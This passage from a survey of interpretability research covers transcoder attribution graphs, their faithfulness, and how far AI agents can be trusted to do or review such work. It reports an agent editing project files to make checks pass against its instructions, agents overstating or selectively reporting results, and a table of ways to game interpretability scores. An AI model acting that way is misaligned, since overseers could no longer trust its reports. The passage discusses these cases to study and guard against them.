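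The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If every node got 90% of its input from non-error nodes, only 59% of the influence would remain after five steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, where completeness averaged 0.902 and the replacement score averaged 0.617 over 100 prompts.

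The prompts in that test are not typical, because Zhuo and colleagues left out any prompt in which the next token had already appeared. This excluded cases like "Aunt Sally", where fixed attention hides the most.

A transcoder can also score better by using more features. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, a transcoder that left 32% of the variance unexplained had a higher replacement score (0.589) than one that left 28% unexplained (0.577). They attribute this to the first having 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the second. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph of all the model's original neurons has no errors and scores 1.0. But a list of every neuron explains very little, so a high score indicates a good explanation only if the graph is also small and its features have accurate labels.

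### Testing a graph by intervention

Both scores come from the graph itself, so neither shows whether the original model works the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls the graph a hypothesis, which becomes a finding only when researchers intervene. Ameisen and colleagues do this by changing a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

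For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit route weakened, the features for approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The model may have used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 this explanation predicts from 6 + 6. The evidence supports separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size well, but it doesn't establish the details of how the model computes the last digit.

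They also tested graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring the effect on later ones. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features affect which others.

Several choices made the intervention tests easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and often pushed them to negative values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, as it is in the graph. The researchers acknowledge that this nearly guarantees that a direct connection between two features will pass, since the experiment largely repeats the calculation that produced the connection. The interventions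 therefore mainly test whether the effect continues through further features to the output.

A stricter test made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then compared how all later activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test, so better reconstruction does not necessarily bring the replacement model's mechanism closer to the original's.

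### The same output by a different route

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs, whether or not it calculates them in the same way. With a cross-layer transcoder, training can even favor a different calculation. Suppose a model detects X in its first layer and uses X to work out Y in its second. A faithful copy needs an active feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder needs only one, because a first-layer feature that detects X can also write Y directly to the second layer's output. This is sparser and has no reconstruction error, but the resulting graph lacks the step from X to Y. If a researcher removed X after the first layer, Y would disappear in the original model but remain in the replacement.

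*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a toy model with a known true circuit. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

Language models show signs of the same thing. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into the first layer. Merging makes graphs easier to read and is harmless if the model is only repeating information. But the chain also included Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another, and the cross-layer graph omitted this. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B, layer 3 had about 14 active features per token and the last layer had fewer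 than one, because earlier features had taken over part of the last layer's output. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but it doesn't show that any particular graph is wrong.

The successful interventions are the main evidence on the other side, since Ameisen and colleagues carried them out in the original model. A transcoder also has to match every layer's output, which rules out some of the computations that a model trained only to give the same answers could use. But matching activations closely is not enough. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by combining layers from the original and the imitation. Without a training term to make the two sets of layers work together, activation error stayed low, but the mixed model's predictions became much less accurate.

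A preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread considers a remedy called Jacobian matching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this method penalises a transcoder when its output responds to small input changes differently from the original layer's. This should rule out transcoders that match the layer's output on the training data but respond differently when the input changes. It may not prevent the shortcut from X to Y, because that depends on how several layers work together.

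### Decomposing the weights

Another approach avoids building a replacement. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is for each part to do one job, so that only a few parts are needed on any given input. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of two parts. The first has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output.

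Removing a part is a definite change to the original model, but removing a transcoder feature isn't always. For example, a layer might multiply two numbers by 5, where the model has packed a hundred features into those two numbers. A transcoder could learn a hundred separate features for this layer, but no change to the layer's four weights would stop it from processing one feature without affecting the others. The layer only multiplies its input by 5, and the hundred features are in that input.

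An outsider can check in seconds whether the parts add up to the original weights, and if they do, there is no reconstruction error to explain. Checking that a few parts are enough on each input is harder, because it requires ablation on a sample of inputs, which has the same limits here as elsewhere. The parts still need labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings, so there is much less evidence for them than for transcoders.

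### Larger models

Researchers outside the large AI companies can now build attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding, displaying and testing feature circuits, and Zhuo and colleagues published the weights of their transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, though people still derive the final circuits by hand.

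The transcoder for Qwen3-8B covers the MLPs in all 36 layers, but on average it leaves 27% of the variance in their outputs unexplained. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. Attention stays fixed, as in the original method.

The computation required is a further obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The number of output weights also grows with the square of the number of layers, and Zhuo and colleagues say the computation this requires kept them from going larger.

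Some researchers have analysed larger models by explaining less of the computation or by not using transcoders. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits that use SAEs only at intervals in the residual stream, which leaves the layers between them unexplained. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes graphs built from the original neurons of Gemma 3 27B, including one for expressions of distress. These graphs need no transcoder, so they don't depend on a replacement working like the original. But the researchers used another language model to pick out the neurons that seemed related to distress or apology, so the distress graph leaves out any neuron whose role that model did not identify.

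## Giving interpretability research to AI agents: which results can be checked

Interpretability takes a lot of skilled labour, including labelling features and interpreting circuits by hand. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps, already do some of this work. But they can produce plausible explanations faster than people can read them. If nobody can easily tell which explanations are right, delegating the work may not increase knowledge.

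### Why checkability limits delegation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a general version of this argument about research into AI safety. If developers can evaluate a result, they can train an agent to produce more like it, or at least notice failures and adjust. If they can't, the agent may learn to flatter the evaluator or exploit flaws in the test. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

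- Some research tries to improve a number, such as a model's loss.
- Ordinary empirical science takes more judgement, but experiments and formal methods such as proofs settle many disputes.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy, often has no decisive experiment or proof, so people can only think and argue about it.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can test, because people have a good record of evaluating it. Agents could then use that research to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Testable research is also safer to delegate if an agent might sabotage it, because people can judge the result without trusting the agent.

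On this view, a guarantee about a modular-addition network is easy to delegate because a program can verify it. A circuit claim is harder to delegate, and a claim that a dictionary is complete is harder still. One reply to Carlsmith helps explain the difficulty with completeness by pointing out that a researcher can usually check an agent's report that an analysis is missing something, but has no comparable way to confirm a report that nothing is missing.

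The case for automating interpretability in particular depends on being able to score progress. In one proposed set-up, an agent invents a method that analyses a model once, without knowing what the analysis will be used for. A second agent uses the analysis on prediction tasks that the first has never seen, such as predicting which training example would lower the model's loss most, or where in an answer the model first reaches 90% confidence in its conclusion. Brute force can supply the right answers, but slowly. The first agent's reward depends on how much more accurate the second agent is with the analysis than without it, and on how much computation the analysis saves.

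Hidden tasks make it harder for agents to succeed with a trick that works on only one task. Even so, the proposal gives only a 5% chance of fully decompiling a network, and a 25% chance of ending up with a collection of task-specific tools and no general insight. It also excludes language models as judges, because agents would learn to exploit the judges' biases. This exclusion makes it hard to include some questions that matter for safety, such as whether any context would make a model behave badly.

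Automatic scoring can show that an agent's method does well in experiments that people designed, but people still have to argue that this success means the method can be trusted where nobody knows the answer. That argument needs as much scrutiny as it would if a person had invented the method. If agents design the experiments too, people have to check those designs and the reasoning behind them. Automation is still useful because a single argument about a good test can cover thousands of results, but people can't safely delegate the choice of test.

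### Agents that explain circuits

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on computers and interventions can test its findings. Tan also thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 of the small transformers that Gupta and colleagues had trained to follow known programs. The agents received each network's circuit and five examples of its inputs and outputs. They had to explain what each of the 163 components did and work out the network's task. In one network, for example, an MLP detects the letter x, and an attention head uses this to calculate what fraction of the tokens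 so far are x.

The agents observed a component's activations, proposed a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the component. If the test refuted the hypothesis, they could propose another, up to a total of three. They then described the component and assigned it one of five general roles.

| Model running the agent | Correct roles | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
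|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role. An agent that assigned that role to every component would score 44%.

In a sample that Khan and colleagues examined by hand, hypotheses from the first three models nearly always fitted the agents' observations. The agents had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were more likely to leave part of a hypothesis unchecked. One agent, for example, hypothesised that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but planned to test only whether the MLP mattered at the spam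 words, not whether it combined anything.

The agents could often get the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4 still identified 60% of the tasks, down from 63%, and Claude identified 65%, down from 75%. They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the networks without prescribing a procedure. It identified as many tasks as the structured agent but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Rewarding agents only for correct answers would therefore do little to encourage the experiments that make those answers trustworthy.

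Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini described only one correctly, though it had the best description and task scores on the small networks. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations correlated with the answer.

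One way to score an agent on ordinary models is to compare its explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six circuits with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but Claude could recite the attention heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. The agent's score dropped when the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results, so it did not depend on memory alone.

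The published explanations can also be wrong. One attention head in a small Pythia model had been labelled a "previous-token head", but in a sample of 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the label would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a check that needs no published answer. They swap weights between two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. On average, the agent's groupings of heads scored better than random groupings but worse than the experts'. The check can show whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether it has described their function correctly.

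### Agents that review research

Agents can also check other researchers' work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which examines a project's code and data as well as its report. It makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: do the results support the conclusions, and does the code follow the plan?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does an independent replication give the same results?
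- Generalisation: do the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task?

They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Some of these failures were minor, such as repeated code, but others undermined the conclusions. One agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about the indirect-object circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so.

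MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, along with 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read the project but not run its code. The human reviews took 2.2 hours on average, while the agent usually needed less than half an hour for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones.

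The reviewers were three of the study's authors, and only one person reviewed each project. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run, which probably increased the number of extra failures. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the researchers had to restrict its access. The agent is therefore useful for finding errors, but a pass from it is weak evidence that a project is sound.

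### Scores an agent could maximise

Researchers could also train agents to improve a score directly. Each of the main scores can rise without any improvement in understanding.

| Score | A way to raise it without understanding more | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bound | Spend more computation, up to running every input | Limit the length of the proof |
| Faithfulness | Add components, choose a lenient ablation, or omit components that oppose the answer | Fix the ablation and circuit size, and report the worst prompts |
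| Reconstruction | Use more active entries, or split features the dictionary already has | Fix the number of active entries and compare with a nearly random dictionary |
| Label score | Favour entries that respond to single words, and test them against unrelated texts | Use closely matched texts and a network with random weights |
| Usefulness on a task | Choose a task that is easy without the tool, or a weak method to compare it with | Use hidden tasks and the best simple methods |

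People can make these mistakes by accident, but training an agent on a score would push it towards them. An accuracy bound is the hardest score to exploit, because a wrong explanation can't make the guarantee false. If researchers also fix the network and the length of the proof, a higher bound has to come from using the network's structure better. The agent might still produce a proof that no person can follow.

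Researchers don't yet have useful bounds for whole language models. Faithfulness, reconstruction and label scores are poor targets by themselves, as Korznikov and colleagues showed for reconstruction using nearly random dictionaries. Tests of usefulness have an advantage over these scores because the right answer can come from outside the explanation.

### Usefulness instead of coverage

Researchers can measure whether a dictionary helps with a task, even though they can't measure its coverage of a language model. A good list of a model's features should be useful for something, so repeated failure would be evidence against the dictionary, though success wouldn't show that it is complete.

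In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The probes did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

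*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in conditions where they might have an advantage, such as scarce data, incorrect labels or new kinds of text. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve the results. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well.

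In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they compared SAEs with a stronger method. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes their negative result more convincing. In a similar earlier case, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

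These results are strong evidence against using SAEs of this kind to detect concepts that people can already label, but weaker evidence about coverage. A probe learns from labelled examples of a concept, while an SAE learns without labels, so the probe can do better even if the SAE's dictionary contains the right feature. Comparisons with probes also don't test whether a dictionary can reveal things nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason for wanting a complete one.

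Auditing games come closer to testing this. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people or agents try to find it. If auditors find 15 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 75% for flaws of that kind, but this is weak evidence of how well they would find flaws that arise in other ways. These games should also compare interpretability tools with other strong methods. In one game, semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative to interpretability tools.

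In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The tools, an SAE and two that describe activations in words, had all helped in earlier auditing games. An automated pipeline found surprising behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts and sampled 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour changed. For example, when a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, the pipeline renamed the parameters to test this explanation.

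Other agents then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Some could use one of the tools, while others saw only the transcript. No tool improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting agents. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never identified the causal link between them.

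Most of the behaviours were simple, and researchers could find the right answers just by running the edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues still see value in such tools when no experiment can reveal the answer, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. But a tool's errors are also hardest to notice in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output are only suggestive. Success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

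In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends full understanding of networks, rather than usefulness, as the goal, and points to recent progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things.

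*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that usefulness tests select methods that beat a benchmark, which may not be the methods that produce understanding. An agent rewarded for usefulness could likewise score well with a collection of task-specific tricks. On the other side, a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could hold a full explanation in their head, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail.

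Researchers can repeat any experiment on a network, which makes individual claims easier to check, but a full explanation of the network could still be very long. A more modest aim is that a person could answer any specific question about the network, given enough time. AI agents could help, because researchers can test their answers one by one. Usefulness seems the better criterion for choosing which tools to rely on now, but researchers still need to test separately whether an explanation is true.

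### Making claims easier to audit

Agents' claims are easier to audit if the standard of success is fixed before the analysis begins, but a threshold is useful only if a wrong explanation could fail to meet it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four thresholds in advance for how closely an explanation of a bracket-checking network should match the network's outputs, weights and responses to interventions. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The predicted effects of interventions were also mathematically equal to the measured ones, apart from small numerical errors. Only the comparison of outputs was a substantive test, and the explanation missed that threshold by a factor of 1.74. The paper makes this clear, but an agent could easily present such results as three passes out of four.

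*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) adds a requirement for controls. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

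In one model, changing the activations along a direction that represented the hint had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. Many studies would have stopped after that comparison. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option the hint named and repeated the whole fitting procedure. The resulting direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said. An agent could run this control routinely, as long as people require it in advance.

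In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For the indirect-object circuit, these would include the assumptions that no other route produces the answer and that replacing activations doesn't switch on a dormant route. Researchers would also test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

An audit of ten well-known papers found none with a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so partially. In a follow-up on 30 papers, 19 to 26 did this, depending on how strictly they were counted. The follow-up used only abstracts and basic publication details, so it can't show whether the papers discuss their assumptions in the main text.

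The audit of the ten papers also seems harsh in places. It records no test that could have refuted the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test. Still, an explicit list of assumptions would give human or AI reviewers something definite to test.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. The community would turn the most useful practices, such as repeating an analysis on a random network, into guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

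For example, once Wu and colleagues had cast doubt on the interventions behind the coset explanation in the dispute over permutation networks, a record of dependencies would have let researchers find every other claim that relied on those interventions, including any made by agents. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need active participation, and warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour.
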